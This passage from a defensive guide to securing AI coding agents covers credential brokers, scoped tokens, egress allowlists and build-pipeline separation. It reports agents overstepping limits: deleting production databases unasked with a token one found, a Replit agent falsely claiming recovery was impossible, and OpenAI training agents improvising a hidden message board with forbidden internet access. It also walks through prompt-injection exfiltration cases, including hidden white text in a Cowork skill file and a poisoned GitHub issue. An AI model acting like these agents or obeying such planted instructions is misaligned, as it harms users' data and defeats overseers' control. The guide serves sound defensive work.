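Some secrets have to stay inside the agent's environment, and limiting what a secret can authorize matters most for those. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* describes a key that lets the environment connect to OpenAI's service. The agent's code can read that key, but the key cannot authorize any other API action. The application's main key, which has much wider powers, stays outside the environment.

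### One request under three designs

Suppose the refund agent needs one shop's error entries from the company's internal log service. The service accepts a web request with a credential in the `Authorization` header.

In the simplest design, the API key is inside the sandbox. The developer's shell holds it in a variable called `LOG_API_KEY`, which the agent's commands inherit. The model writes a curl command containing the variable's name, the shell fills in the key, and the log service returns the log entries. The model doesn't need to see the key in a normal run. But any command in the sandbox can read the variable, so an attacker who controls the agent can print the key or send it elsewhere. The attacker can then use it from any machine that can reach the log service until it expires or someone revokes it.

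Storing the key in a secrets manager does little to protect it if the harness then copies it into the sandbox. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant project, calls such values agent-readable and warns that the agent can print, transmit or save them. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) describes an intermediate approach, in which the harness exports a secret only to commands that mention it and masks it in the output. This prevents many accidental leaks into the conversation, but a hostile command can still send the key to another server without displaying it.

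The second design gives the agent a short-lived, scoped token. A service outside the sandbox identifies the session and issues a token that lets the agent read one shop's refund errors for 15 minutes. The log service checks the token's expiry time and scope before it responds. An attacker can still copy the token, but can use it only to read that shop's refund errors until it expires. The design fails if the sandbox also contains the long-lived login used to obtain new tokens, since the attacker will take that instead.

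A service can also tie a token to a cryptographic key, so that a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. OAuth has a mechanism for this called DPoP. This does not help if the key is in a file next to the token, so Ganesan proposes keeping the key in secure hardware.

In the third design, the sandbox contains a placeholder or no credential at all, and a broker outside it adds the real key. The broker is a proxy on the host that checks the request's destination, writes the key into the header and forwards the request. A ZenML tutorial includes a log of a request that leaves the agent's environment without a token and arrives at an internal wiki with one. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment that used the same arrangement after an audit found keys scattered across shell start-up files, `.env` files and configuration files that any account could read.

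An ordinary proxy cannot add a header to the agent's HTTPS requests because they are encrypted. Anthropic gives two solutions. The proxy can decrypt each request, change it and encrypt it again, which requires the sandbox to trust the proxy's certificate. Alternatively, the agent can use a custom tool, such as an MCP server, that makes the authenticated request from outside the sandbox.

| Design | What the attacker can copy | Where it works | When it stops working | What it allows until then |
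|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key in the sandbox | The key | Any machine that can reach the service | When it expires or someone cancels it | Everything the key permits |
| Short-lived scoped token | The token | Any machine that can reach the service, unless tied to a key | Within 15 minutes | Reading one shop's refund errors |
| Broker | No working credential | Only through the broker | When the session ends or the broker refuses | Any request the broker accepts |

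Kenney and colleagues tested a broker with 16 probes in September 2026, and all 16 gave the expected result. Code in the sandbox made an authenticated request to GitHub, yet the researchers found no credential in its environment, its own request headers or the file locations they checked. The broker also did not send the credential to three unrelated servers that repeat back whatever they receive. The researchers were testing their own company's product on a small scale and did not try redirects or a compromised destination. One connector failed to log in because it put the key in a header when the provider expected it in the web address. The error exposed nothing, but a company should test each connector before relying on it.

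### Misuse without theft

A broker keeps the credential hidden from the agent but doesn't check whether a request is appropriate, so an attacker who controls the agent can still use the broker to do anything the credential permits.

According to Ganesan, in a 2025 attack on agents using GitHub's MCP server, an attacker planted instructions in an issue in a public repository. An agent that read the issue then opened the user's private repositories and published their contents in a public pull request. The attacker didn't need a copy of the user's token because the agent used it for him, and the token covered every repository the user could reach. The same attack would have worked if a broker had held the token.

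Docker's *Manage credentials* explains that when Docker's sandbox forwards the developer's SSH agent, processes inside can request signatures but cannot copy a private key. While the forwarding lasts, a hostile process could therefore use these signatures to log in to any server that the sandbox can reach and that accepts the developer's keys.

Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats before and after adding their broker, judging likelihood and impact on a scale up to 25. The score for finding credentials in the running environment fell from 20 to 4. The score for a connector with excessive permissions fell only from 20 to 15, because a token with write access keeps that access when a broker holds it. They acknowledge that these scores are opinions, but the GitHub case supports the ranking.

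The company therefore has to narrow access in two places. The log service should issue a credential that can read refund errors and nothing else. The broker should then check the method and path of each request, accepting a GET request for the refund errors of the shop in question and refusing a request to export every shop's logs. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) goes further with a prototype that gives the agent narrowly defined actions instead of general access to a service, while the broker carries out the web requests and SSH commands itself. Limits on request rate and size, which *Caging the Agents* also describes, can slow a bulk theft that gets past the path rules.

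Convenient set-up instructions can give an agent far too much access. Docker's documentation suggests supplying the GitHub credential with `gh auth token`, which prints the token from the developer's existing GitHub login. The broker keeps this token out of the sandbox, but the agent can still do whatever that login allows. Docker also makes stored service secrets available to every sandbox by default. The payments company should create a separate GitHub credential limited to one repository and attach it to one sandbox with the `--sandbox` option.

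The broker runs on the host, so the company has to protect it too. Docker can run a helper program to fetch a secret when the proxy needs it. Docker advises users to store that program outside any folder the sandbox can write to. Otherwise, the agent could rewrite the helper, which would later run on the host with the developer's access.

### Lifetime and scope

A 90-day key remains usable 8,640 times as long as a 15-minute token. A thief who steals either credential at a random moment in its life has, on average, 45 days left on the key or seven and a half minutes on the token, which is the same ratio.

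In practice, the advantage of short-lived tokens is often smaller, because an attacker who still controls the agent can obtain new ones. If the attacker takes over at the start of a one-hour session and receives a final 15-minute token just before it ends, the access lasts 75 minutes. A 90-day key lasts 1,728 times as long. Short-lived tokens help most when the attacker has lost control of the agent and has only a copied token.

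A credential's scope matters as much as its lifetime because software can copy a lot of data before even a short-lived token expires. Suppose the payments company holds two million shopper records, spread evenly over 500 shops. With a 15-minute token that can read all of them, an attacker making 100 requests a second, with 50 records in each reply, could copy the entire collection in 400 seconds. If the token could also delete records, a single request might be enough to erase them all. A 90-day key that can read only one shop's records would expose at most the 4,000 records the shop has now, plus any it adds before the key expires.

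The refund agent's token should cover one shop and expire within minutes. A short lifetime can't make up for broad permissions, and a token with narrow permissions that never expires will still work after it is no longer needed.

### Permissions that end with the task

A token that expires on a timer can outlast the agent's need for it. If the agent needs the error log for two minutes, a 15-minute token leaves 13 minutes in which a later prompt injection can use it. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a system that sits between the model and its tools and ties each permission to the part of the task that required it.

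Before the task starts, someone writes a contract that lists the files and tools the agent gets at once, the extra ones it may request, the events that end each extra permission, and the actions that are always forbidden. In the paper's main example, the agent has to add a timeout option to some code, starting with access to one source file and its test. When it needs a second source file, it requests access under a rule in the contract, and PORTICO issues *handles*, temporary references that work only for that file and only for reading or writing. Once the tests pass, PORTICO cancels the handles and removes them from the agent's list of tools. The model cannot prolong its access by claiming that it still has work to do, because only trusted events count, such as the result of a test PORTICO launched.

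Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed the work in all ten runs of one test. When the agent then tried to reread a file after its permission should have ended, PORTICO refused all ten attempts, while the other version allowed them. In six further cases, a model received a malicious instruction to reuse an old permission for a file change, a Git change or a network request. PORTICO blocked all six actions, while the other version carried them out.

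These clear differences show that cancellation works as designed. They don't measure how often a leftover permission leads to harm in ordinary use, because every test included an attempt to reuse one. The paper's broader finding of no forbidden actions under PORTICO also calls for caution, because the same contract defined both what the system blocked and what the scorer counted as forbidden.

PORTICO's tighter control reduced the number of tasks completed. On tasks that often required extra files, it finished 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 for a fixed allowlist. In a supplementary test on real repositories, it succeeded in 31 of 42 cases, while the version that never withdrew permissions succeeded in all 42. Some contracts ended access too early or offered no way to renew it. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long the contracts take to write, which could determine whether a 40-developer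 company would use them.

PORTICO governs tool permissions and does not manage stored secrets. If the agent has already copied an API key, cancelling a file handle will not disable the key, and anything the model has read stays in its context. A credential broker could still use the same idea. The payments company's broker could open access to the log service when the harness starts the diagnosis and close it when the test suite passes, with a 15-minute limit in case that signal never arrives.

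### Whose identity the agent uses

Many agents use the developer's own login. The log service then cannot distinguish the developer's requests from the agent's, and an administrator who wants to stop the agent has to cancel the login the developer also needs. Giving the agent its own identity solves both problems.

When a developer is present, the agent should use a delegated identity. OAuth's token exchange supports this with a token that names a *subject*, the person on whose behalf a request is made, and an *actor*, the program making it. An entry in the log service could then show that the refund agent read one shop's errors on a particular developer's behalf. The service should allow a request only if both the developer and the agent have permission to make it. Otherwise, a developer could ask an agent with wider access to fetch records that the developer has no right to see. Security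 researchers call this the *confused deputy* problem.

The nightly package update runs without a developer present, so it needs its own account with a named owner. That account should not inherit the permissions of the engineer who created the job.

Zou and colleagues object that agent systems often identify agents by strings the agents declare themselves, which don't prove who authorized a request. In Ganesan's design, a separate program holds the agent's keys in secure hardware, and a person uses a passkey to approve what each key may do. An agent can give another agent only narrower authority than its own. Ganesan has not yet built the full system, so these protections are still claims about a design.

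Existing products use simpler versions of this approach. Claude Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host's keychain and gives its virtual machine a restricted token for each session. Cancelling that token doesn't affect the user's login. Claude Code's Remote Control feature, which links a web page to a session on the developer's machine, uses several short-lived credentials, each with its own purpose and expiry time. Anthropic has not decided whether an agent should have its own identity everywhere or act as an extension of its user, and suggests the answer may be a mixture.

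Cancelling the refund agent's access must leave the developer's account working. But disabling the developer's account, for example when he leaves the company, must also end every agent session that relies on his permissions.

Cancellation can also take effect later than an administrator expects. Some services verify a token's signature and expiry time but don't check with the issuer that it is still valid, so a cancelled token may work until it expires. With a 15-minute token, the delay is at most 15 minutes. Docker's proxy adds another delay because it keeps secrets from external sources for 55 minutes by default. If the company replaces a key in its secrets manager, the proxy may continue to send the old one during that time. This is harmless only if the service has already stopped accepting the old key.

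Another Docker default could undo the revocation. When an administrator removes a sandbox's own secret, the proxy falls back to the global secret for the same service, if there is one. Someone who cancels the refund agent's narrow GitHub credential could therefore give the agent the developer's broad one. The payments company should delete the global secret first, then send a request from the sandbox and confirm that GitHub refuses it.

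## Controlling the agent's outbound connections

The refund agent has to read some private data, including source code and one shop's error entries. Egress control limits where that data can go.

### The path of one request

Suppose the tests fail because a package is missing, and the agent runs `npm install` to download it from `registry.npmjs.org`, the public registry for JavaScript packages.

The computer first asks a resolver, a server that looks up names in the Domain Name System (DNS), for the registry's numeric address. If the resolver doesn't have the answer, it forwards the query to a name server that the domain's owner controls, so the lookup itself can carry data out. A hostile command can encode part of a file as a name such as `mzxw6ytboi.attacker.example`, and the attacker's name server receives that text even if a firewall blocks the connection that would follow. A name can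 hold about 250 characters. If 200 of them carry five bits each, one lookup moves 125 bytes, and a 2,000-byte credentials file takes 16 lookups.

The remedy for leaks through DNS lookups is to give the sandbox no DNS resolver and have the proxy look up a name only after checking it against the allowlist. Anthropic says Claude Code's sandbox does the check and the lookup in this order. Filtering DNS lookups can fail, as OpenAI found on September 20, 2026.

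A permitted hostname can also resolve to an unexpected address, such as 169.254.169.254, where many cloud servers can obtain their credentials. Claude Code and Codex both refuse hostnames that resolve to that address or to the machine itself. OpenAI describes the Codex check as best-effort, because fully preventing such connections would require making sure that each connection goes to the same address that Codex checked.

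Programs learn about the proxy from variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY` but can ignore them, so enforcement depends on removing every other route. On Linux, Claude Code runs each sandboxed command in a network namespace with no outside connection. On a Mac, Seatbelt by default blocks connections other than the one to the proxy. Docker blocks raw TCP and UDP connections from its sandboxes to outside services. GitHub's *Agentic Workflow Firewall* puts the rules in the host's packet filter, outside the containers it restricts.

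npm sends the proxy the hostname and port it needs, `registry.npmjs.org` and 443, and the proxy checks the hostname against its list. npm and the registry then encrypt everything else, so an ordinary proxy can measure how much data passes but can't read the encrypted request's method, path, account or contents.

The proxy can't even reliably verify the destination. Many websites share the front-end servers of a large hosting network. A program can give the proxy a permitted name and then name a different site inside the encrypted request, and the shared server may deliver the request to that site. Anthropic warns that code in Claude Code's sandbox may be able to use this technique, called *domain fronting*.

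The registry controls what a request can do once it arrives. npm's registry accepts new packages at the same address it serves downloads from. If a rule allows that domain, a hostile command could use the attacker's own publishing token to upload the company's source code as a package.

### How files left Claude Cowork through a permitted domain

The approved domains for Claude Cowork's virtual machine included `api.anthropic.com`. In January 2026, two days after the product's release, the security firm PromptArmor showed in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* how an attacker could use that domain to steal files. Willison (2026) drew attention to it on January 14 in a post with the same title. Anthropic's account describes the same method but does not name the outside reporter.

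In the demonstration, the victim connected Cowork to a folder of confidential property documents. He then uploaded a Word file disguised as a *skill*, a set of reusable instructions for Claude. The file contained instructions hidden in white one-point text on a white background. When the victim asked Claude to analyse his documents with the skill, Claude followed the hidden instructions.

The instructions were for Claude to use curl to send the largest available file to Anthropic's file upload service with the attacker's API key, which determined which account received the file. The egress proxy checked the destination and allowed the request because the domain was permitted. No step required the victim's approval. The attacker could then open the file in his own Anthropic account and ask Claude about it. The file contained financial figures and partial Social Security numbers.

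That demonstration used the small model Claude Haiku. The firm also got Opus 4.5 to upload customer records the same way, after a user who was developing an AI tool gave it a malicious integration guide. PromptArmor says Johann Rehberger had reported the flaw in claude.ai before Cowork existed, and that Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it.

Anthropic fixed Cowork by adding a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API. This proxy passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects requests made with an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that could turn a permitted request into an outside connection by making Anthropic's servers fetch something from another address.

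The repair allows requests to the permitted domain only under one identity. It does not examine the files or judge whether an upload makes sense. Anthropic could not make this check on its servers, because there a request from Cowork looks like one from any other customer's program. The request's origin can be identified only inside the virtual machine. Running the check there probably has a drawback, since an attacker who gained full control of the virtual machine could try to tamper with a proxy inside it.

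Anthropic had treated the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but it now recommends treating each entry as permission to use every function the domain offers. When it allowed `api.anthropic.com`, it also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account. A company reviewing its own allowlist should check who can open an account at each destination and what that account could receive. Anyone can open an account at a public code host or a cloud storage service and use it to receive whole files.

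### Setting the rules

The list of allowed hosts should start empty, and administrators need to know which settings let commands reach hosts that aren't on it. In Codex, setting `network_access = true` gives commands unrestricted network access unless `network_proxy` is also on. With the proxy on and no domain rules, commands cannot reach any outside destination. Claude Code's list also starts empty once the sandbox is on, but its `bypassPermissions` mode allows unlisted hosts unless an administrator has locked the list.

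The managed settings recommended earlier for the company's laptops still let developers approve new hosts themselves. When a command needs a new host, the developer sees a prompt. If he chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves the permission in his user settings, where it applies to every project. The company should therefore add `allowManagedDomainsOnly`, which removes the prompt and allows only the hosts the administrator has listed.

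The agent should not be able to change the proxy or its rules. Claude Code's built-in proxy runs on the laptop, outside the sandbox. A company can replace it with its own proxy, but Claude Code's domain lists then no longer apply to traffic sent through it. Commands can use either of two proxy ports, one for web traffic and one for other connections, so if the company replaces only one, the two will follow different rules. If the built-in proxy instead forwards permitted traffic to a corporate proxy, Claude Code's lists still apply, but the corporate proxy resolves the domain names and has to refuse local addresses itself.

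Some tools can't use a proxy. Most database drivers and plain `ssh` fail inside Claude Code's sandbox even when their destination is on the allowlist. Anthropic's workaround is to exclude the command from the sandbox, which removes both its network and file limits. A developer on a Mac who excludes `git push` to make SSH work therefore lets Git send the repository to any host. Switching the remote to HTTPS instead keeps Git behind the proxy.

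Different tasks need different lists. Codex has named permission profiles, a beta feature, that can hold one list per task. This profile lets commands reach a card network's documentation and no other site:

```toml
default_permissions = "refund-fix"

[permissions.refund-fix]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.refund-fix.network]
enabled = true

[permissions.refund-fix.network.domains]
"docs.cards.example" = "allow"
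```

OpenAI warns that if any loaded configuration file contains the older `sandbox_mode` setting, Codex normally ignores the profile and uses the older settings. An administrator should therefore confirm that a request to an unlisted site fails.

Claude Code's auto mode can allow extra hosts for a single command. Claude lists the extra hosts the command needs, a classifier reviews them together with the command, and the permission ends when the command does. This limits how long the agent can reach a host, but an attacker may be able to fool the classifier. Locking the list of allowed hosts to the administrator's entries turns the feature off.

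Limits on methods and accounts narrow what an agent can do on a permitted domain. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* explains that Codex cloud can restrict requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the methods that normally read data. Its example is a GitHub issue with a command that sends the repository's latest commit to an outside server with POST. A read-only rule would block that command, but not a GET request with the same data in the URL, which an attacker who runs the destination server could read in the server's logs. The rule therefore works best alongside a short list of permitted domains that attackers don't control.

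Claude Code's cloud sessions offer a good model for restricting access to accounts. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes a separate GitHub proxy that allows pushes only to the session's current branch and API requests only to repositories attached to the session. An agent following a hostile instruction can still write to that branch, but the proxy should stop it from pushing the code to a stranger's repository.

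Installing dependencies needs more network access than fixing code, so the two should happen separately. Codex cloud does this with a separate set-up phase, but a malicious package can still run its installation script during that phase, with access to the internet and any secrets the team has stored for set-up. The payments company should install only the exact versions recorded in the project's lockfile, using a registry login that can't publish. No production secrets should be available during set-up.

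In Claude Code's cloud sessions, by contrast, one access level governs both the set-up script and the session itself, and changing the permitted hosts makes the set-up script run again. If a team installs packages and then cuts off the same environment's network, the next installation will probably fail.

An internal package mirror is safer than the public registries, as long as the agent can't write to it. In May 2026, an agent in a training run at OpenAI left a note in Artifactory, a package repository, asking other agents for a missing file. OpenAI identifies the note as the first entry on a message board that its agents improvised. Later that month, an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled an incident in July did not know about the board.

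Someone must therefore read the firewall's records and know whom to tell. When GitHub blocks a request from its Copilot cloud agent, it adds a warning to the pull request, where a reviewer can see the address and the command responsible. GitHub's Agentic Workflow Firewall also logs permitted requests, which matters because no request is blocked in a theft like the one from Cowork. The firewall saves these logs in a temporary directory, so a company that deletes its build machines has to export the logs first.

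If 30 laptops show refused connections to the same address, the cause is probably a tool checking for updates. The reviewer should investigate a single refusal that occurs just after the agent read an unfamiliar web page. In either case, the reviewer should not add the host to the allowlist merely to stop the warning.

### Connections a local firewall may miss

Several of the agent's tools connect from outside the sandbox. Claude Code's WebFetch tool, which retrieves web pages, follows permission rules instead of the sandbox's domain list. A WebFetch rule that allows a site also opens that site to shell commands, unless the administrator has locked the list. But removing a site from the sandbox's list doesn't stop WebFetch from visiting it, so the company has to set both the list and the WebFetch rules.

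Web search sends the agent's query to the search provider, so a hostile page can leak a configuration file's contents if it causes the model to include them in a query. By default, Codex answers searches from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching pages live, which reduces exposure to hostile pages. OpenAI still advises treating the results as untrusted. Running Codex with full access changes the default to live results. The payments company can set `web_search = "disabled"` for tasks that involve customer data.

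MCP servers create more outbound channels. A local server runs outside the shell sandbox and can connect to anything the laptop can reach. A remote server receives whatever the agent passes to it, and its owner can change its behaviour after the company has approved it. Anthropic advises using fake data first to test servers that are not in its reviewed directory.

In Claude Code's cloud sessions, traffic to remote MCP connectors goes through Anthropic's servers, so a connector works even if its host is not on the session's allowlist. A firewall on the company's network could detect, at most, an encrypted connection to Anthropic. The same limit applies to provider-hosted tools in general. The provider's servers make the outside request, so blocking the destination on the laptop has no effect.

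The company needs to list these tools, note what data each tool's operator stores, and decide how to handle each one. It can bring local MCP servers, hooks and file tools under the firewall by running the whole harness in a container or virtual machine. For provider-hosted tools, it has to use the provider's settings.

### Network controls in current coding agents

The products differ in how closely they can define a destination and in which traffic avoids the rules.

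| Product | Network default | Finest built-in limit for ordinary traffic | Traffic outside those limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on a laptop | Sandbox off; empty list once on | Host and port | WebFetch, web search, MCP servers, hooks, excluded commands |
| Codex on a laptop | Off for commands | Host, with wildcards | Web search has its own setting |
| Codex cloud | Off for the agent | Domain and HTTP method | Set-up scripts |
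| Claude Code cloud session | "Trusted" list | Domain | MCP connectors; GitHub has its own proxy |
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | Firewall on, with a recommended list | Web address, including the path | MCP servers and set-up steps |

The default lists are broad because their vendors want ordinary builds to work. Anthropic's "Trusted" list includes `*.amazonaws.com`, which covers storage and servers that anyone can rent from Amazon, and `*.googleapis.com`, which includes Google's storage service. Anthropic says its security proxy also filters content, but describes the filtering only in general terms. OpenAI's list of common dependencies includes `github.com`, `google.com` and `azure.com`. Either list would be a poor boundary for an agent that reads shoppers' data.

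The same entry can also mean different things in different products. In GitHub's settings, `packages.example.com` covers that host and all its subdomains, while in Codex it covers only that host. An internal package mirror may work in Claude Code but fail in Codex. Claude Code connects to a permitted company hostname that resolves to a private address, but Codex blocks it unless the administrator makes an exception for local addresses.

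Administrators' control over an agent's network access varies by product. GitHub lets an organization's owners fix the firewall settings and stop repositories from adding rules, though by default it leaves these choices to each repository. Anthropic offers shared cloud environments, but developers also have personal ones, and an administrator can't push one allowlist to them all. Cursor lets team administrators set a default network mode for its cloud agents, and one mode permits only connections on the customer's list. Kiro's *Internet Access* describes three levels for Amazon's web agent, from the minimum connections it needs to the open internet, as well as a custom list.

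### Whether to inspect encrypted traffic

A proxy that decrypts traffic, as some credential brokers do, can enforce rules on methods, paths and accounts. Anthropic recommends this kind of proxy where domain fronting is a serious threat. Claude Code's built-in proxy has an experimental setting, `network.tlsTerminate`, that decrypts traffic so the proxy can insert credentials, but it doesn't filter the contents.

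Searching the decrypted contents for secrets is less dependable than checking the account. An attacker can tell the agent to encode or encrypt a file first, as the phishing prompt at Anthropic did with the cloud credentials. A filter that looks for card numbers or key formats would then find no match. The Cowork fix avoids this problem because it checks whose token the request carries rather than the file's contents.

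Decryption also exposes source code, login tokens and customer data to the proxy in readable form. If the proxy stores full requests to the model provider, the bug fix with 30 tool calls would put 31 copies of the shopper's name in the company's log, and the 30-day deletion promise would cover that log. The private key that signs the proxy's certificates needs protection too, because anyone who stole it and controlled the network route could impersonate any website to the sandboxes.

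Some programs stop working behind such a proxy. On a Mac, several command-line tools written in Go reject the proxy's certificate unless the administrator weakens another part of Claude Code's network isolation.

The payments company should decrypt traffic only for destinations where it needs to check a method, path or account and can't do so elsewhere. It can usually make those checks at services it runs itself. For example, a package mirror that gives the agent a read-only account will refuse an upload without any proxy reading the traffic. Where the company does decrypt, its log should record the time, session, host, method, size and decision, but leave out request bodies, authorization headers and the part of the URL after the question mark, which often carries data.

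### An allowlist for the payments company

The refund agent and the nightly package update can share most of the following list, but neither needs every entry. All the hostnames except Anthropic's are invented.

| Entry | Used for | Limit | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| `packages.pay.example:443` | Installing packages | Read-only account; set-up phase only for nightly jobs | Downloading a malicious package; passing requested package names to public registries |
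| `git.pay.example:443` | Fetching code and proposing changes | One repository and one working branch | Putting private data in a commit that everyone with access to the repository can read |
| `logs.pay.example:443` | Reading refund errors | Broker accepts only GET requests for one shop | Bringing shoppers' data into the transcript and to the model provider |
| `docs.cards.example:443` | Reading the card network's documentation | GET requests, if the proxy decrypts them | Reading hostile instructions on a compromised page; sending data to the site's owner in an address |
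| `api.anthropic.com:443` | Model calls from nightly jobs | Proxy accepts only the company's own credential | Sending everything the agent reads to the provider; using any provider-hosted tool left on |

The port numbers matter because Claude Code allows every port for an entry without one. Claude Code can't enforce most of the other limits in the table, so the company has to set them at the service, the broker or its own proxy.

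The Anthropic entry belongs only on the list for nightly jobs, where the harness runs inside the virtual machine. On the laptops, the harness connects to Anthropic from outside the shell sandbox, and sandboxed commands have no reason to connect to it. Leaving the domain off the laptops' list blocks the Cowork attack from a sandboxed command, even if the attacker supplies a working key.

The list omits public package registries, public code hosts and general cloud storage. If a task needs one of them, an engineer should approve it for that task, record what data the agent could send to a stranger's account there, and set a date for removing it.

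## Protecting repositories and production systems

The refund agent is allowed to push code to the company's code host so that it can fix bugs. No sandbox or network rule will block a change that refunds every shopper twice. If the agent can also merge and deploy that change, the fault reaches production through permissions the company granted deliberately.

Agents' permissions are growing. Anthropic writes that it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. With more access, a single failure could do more damage, so the code host, the build system and the production database each need their own limits. In general, the agent should be able to propose a change, but someone else should have to put it into effect.

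### Proposing without merging

The agent should work on a disposable copy of one repository, preferably a fresh clone. A Git *worktree* is a second working folder attached to an existing repository. Worktrees are convenient for running several agents at once, but they share the original's history, branches and hooks. An agent that can write to this shared data could delete the developer's other unpushed work. A clone made with `--depth 1` also leaves out earlier commits, which may contain a key. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent gets a temporary environment for each task, and according to Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* it can access only the repository it is working in.

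The main branch should be a *protected branch*, which the code host changes only when a proposed change, called a pull request, meets set conditions such as passing tests and an approving review. GitHub lets its agent push to a single branch and open draft pull requests, but not mark them as ready for review, approve them or merge them.

Giving the agent its own identity helps with credentials, but it could let a developer alone approve a change he requested. GitHub stops people from approving their own pull requests, but that rule doesn't cover the requester when the agent is the author. GitHub prevents this for its own agent by not counting the requester's approval toward the required number. If a scheduled automation opened the pull request, the person who created the automation can't approve it. The payments company needs an equivalent rule for every other agent it uses. If its code host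 can't identify who requested a change, the company can require two approvals from people, so that at least one comes from someone other than the requester.

GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a preview feature that lets Copilot's approval count toward the approvals required to merge. The feature is off by default, administrators can limit it to certain file paths, and new commits cancel the approval. In a repository that requires one approval, a developer could use it to merge code that his agent wrote and no second person has read. The company might accept that for documentation but should not accept it for refund code.

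Limiting who can dismiss a review also helps protect a repository. Until recently, anyone with write access to a GitHub repository could dismiss a review that blocked a merge, including an agent that pushes code. The newsletter Main Branch reports that administrators can now name the people, teams or apps allowed to dismiss reviews.

GitHub's agent also scans its own code for security flaws, exposed secrets and dependencies with known problems. These scans help the reviewer, but code can pay a refund twice without containing a security flaw, so the reviewer still has to understand what the refund code should do. Each of the agent's commits links to the session log, where the reviewer can see how the agent arrived at the change.

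### Build jobs that run the agent's code

A build system tests each proposed change by running the code on a server. If the test job holds a deployment key, any test the agent wrote can read that key, even if the company kept it out of the agent's sandbox.

GitHub's build service, GitHub Actions, follows instructions in *workflow* files stored in the repository. By default, it treats Copilot as an outside contributor and waits for a person to approve each workflow run. Waiting slows down testing, so GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) introduced a setting that skips this approval. GitHub warns that unreviewed code may then gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets. A company that uses this setting should first remove secrets and write access from its test jobs, which makes running them automatically much less risky.

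That protection fails if the agent can edit the workflow file and request the secrets again. GitHub tells reviewers to take special care with changes to the `.github/workflows/` directory. The payments company should require a named owner to approve changes to those files and the build scripts they call. A script that is harmless in a test job, where there is nothing to steal, will later run in the release job with access to a publishing credential.

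The coding-agent project Cline had a build-system failure of this kind in February 2026. According to Rizwan's *Post-mortem* (2026), Cline had added a workflow in which Claude sorted incoming issues and could run shell commands. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the workflow by opening an issue, which Rizwan calls "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

The issue-sorting job could only read the code and write to issues. But it shared a build cache (files saved from one job to speed up later ones) with the nightly release job, which held the publishing credentials. A security researcher reported the flaw on January 1, and Cline did not act until he published it on February 9. Cline then removed the workflow within 30 minutes but deleted the wrong npm token while replacing its credentials. On February 17, someone used the token that was still active to publish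 an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line program.

The version was available for about eight hours and installed an unrelated open-source program without the user's consent. Cline found no malicious code in it and no unauthorized commits in its repository, so the limits on writing code had worked. But Cline had not restricted who could start the agent, separated the issue-sorting and release jobs, or required a second approval before publication. It has since removed the AI workflow, stopped using caches in jobs that handle publishing credentials, and replaced its stored npm token with a short-lived identity for each release.

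Four months later, GitHub changed its defaults so that jobs an outsider can trigger can still read the main branch's cache but no longer write to it (*Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026). This would probably have blocked the route from Cline's issue-sorting job to its release job. But scheduled jobs still have write access. If the payments company ran its nightly package update as a scheduled GitHub job, code from a malicious package could alter cached files that a release job later restores. A newer setting, `cache-mode`, lets the company limit cache access for each job.

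The payments company should divide the work as follows.

| | Test job | Release job |
|---|---|---|
| Code it runs | Any proposed change | Only commits merged into the protected branch |
| Who can start it | Anyone who can push a branch, including the agent | Named release engineers |
| Credentials | Read access to one repository | A publishing identity that expires after the run |
| Cache | Its own | None |
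| Machine | New for each job | New for each job, from a separate group |
| Result | Test results and logs | A package that waits for approval |

The code host should enforce the rule in the second row. GitHub (2026) gives the example of an organization that lets only maintainers, not everyone with write access, start release workflows by hand.

The control in the last row stops an attacker from publishing with only a stolen build credential. *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (Ose and Steindler, 2026) describes an optional npm feature that holds each new version until someone approves it with two-factor authentication. npm introduced the feature in May 2026, three months after the Cline incident.

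They also report that Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies, now waits until a release is at least three days old before proposing it, except for security fixes. The payments company's nightly job should do the same. With a three-day wait, the job would have skipped the unauthorized Cline release, because Cline replaced it the same day.

### Keeping production out of reach

In July 2025, an agent from the software platform Replit deleted a production database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software founders. SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding* says the database held 1,206 records of executives and a similar number of company profiles. The user had told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to change anything. The agent then claimed that recovery was impossible, but SaaStr recovered the data.

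Development and production used the same database, so these written instructions were the only barrier. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, SaaStr's founder described the project as a demo app, although the deleted data was real. Replit's chief executive called the deletion "unacceptable", NDTV reports, and the company began separating development and production databases automatically.

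The payments company should go further and run production in a separate cloud account with its own logins. An agent that found a credential for the test account then couldn't use it in production.

An incident in April 2026 shows why the credential's reach matters. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane describes how a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of his company, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Abdelwahab gives the account of the hosting provider, Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem when it found a Railway token on the user's machine and used it to delete the database, which nobody had asked it to do.

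The token gave access to everything in the account. Railway also offered tokens limited to one project and one environment, but Abdelwahab admits that Railway's set-up process did not make the choice clear. PocketOS had no credential limited to the environment the agent was working in, and deletions through Railway's API took effect immediately.

According to Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* (2026), Amazon blamed a misconfigured role for an outage involving its coding agent Kiro and called the AI tool's involvement a coincidence, but then made peer review mandatory for production access.

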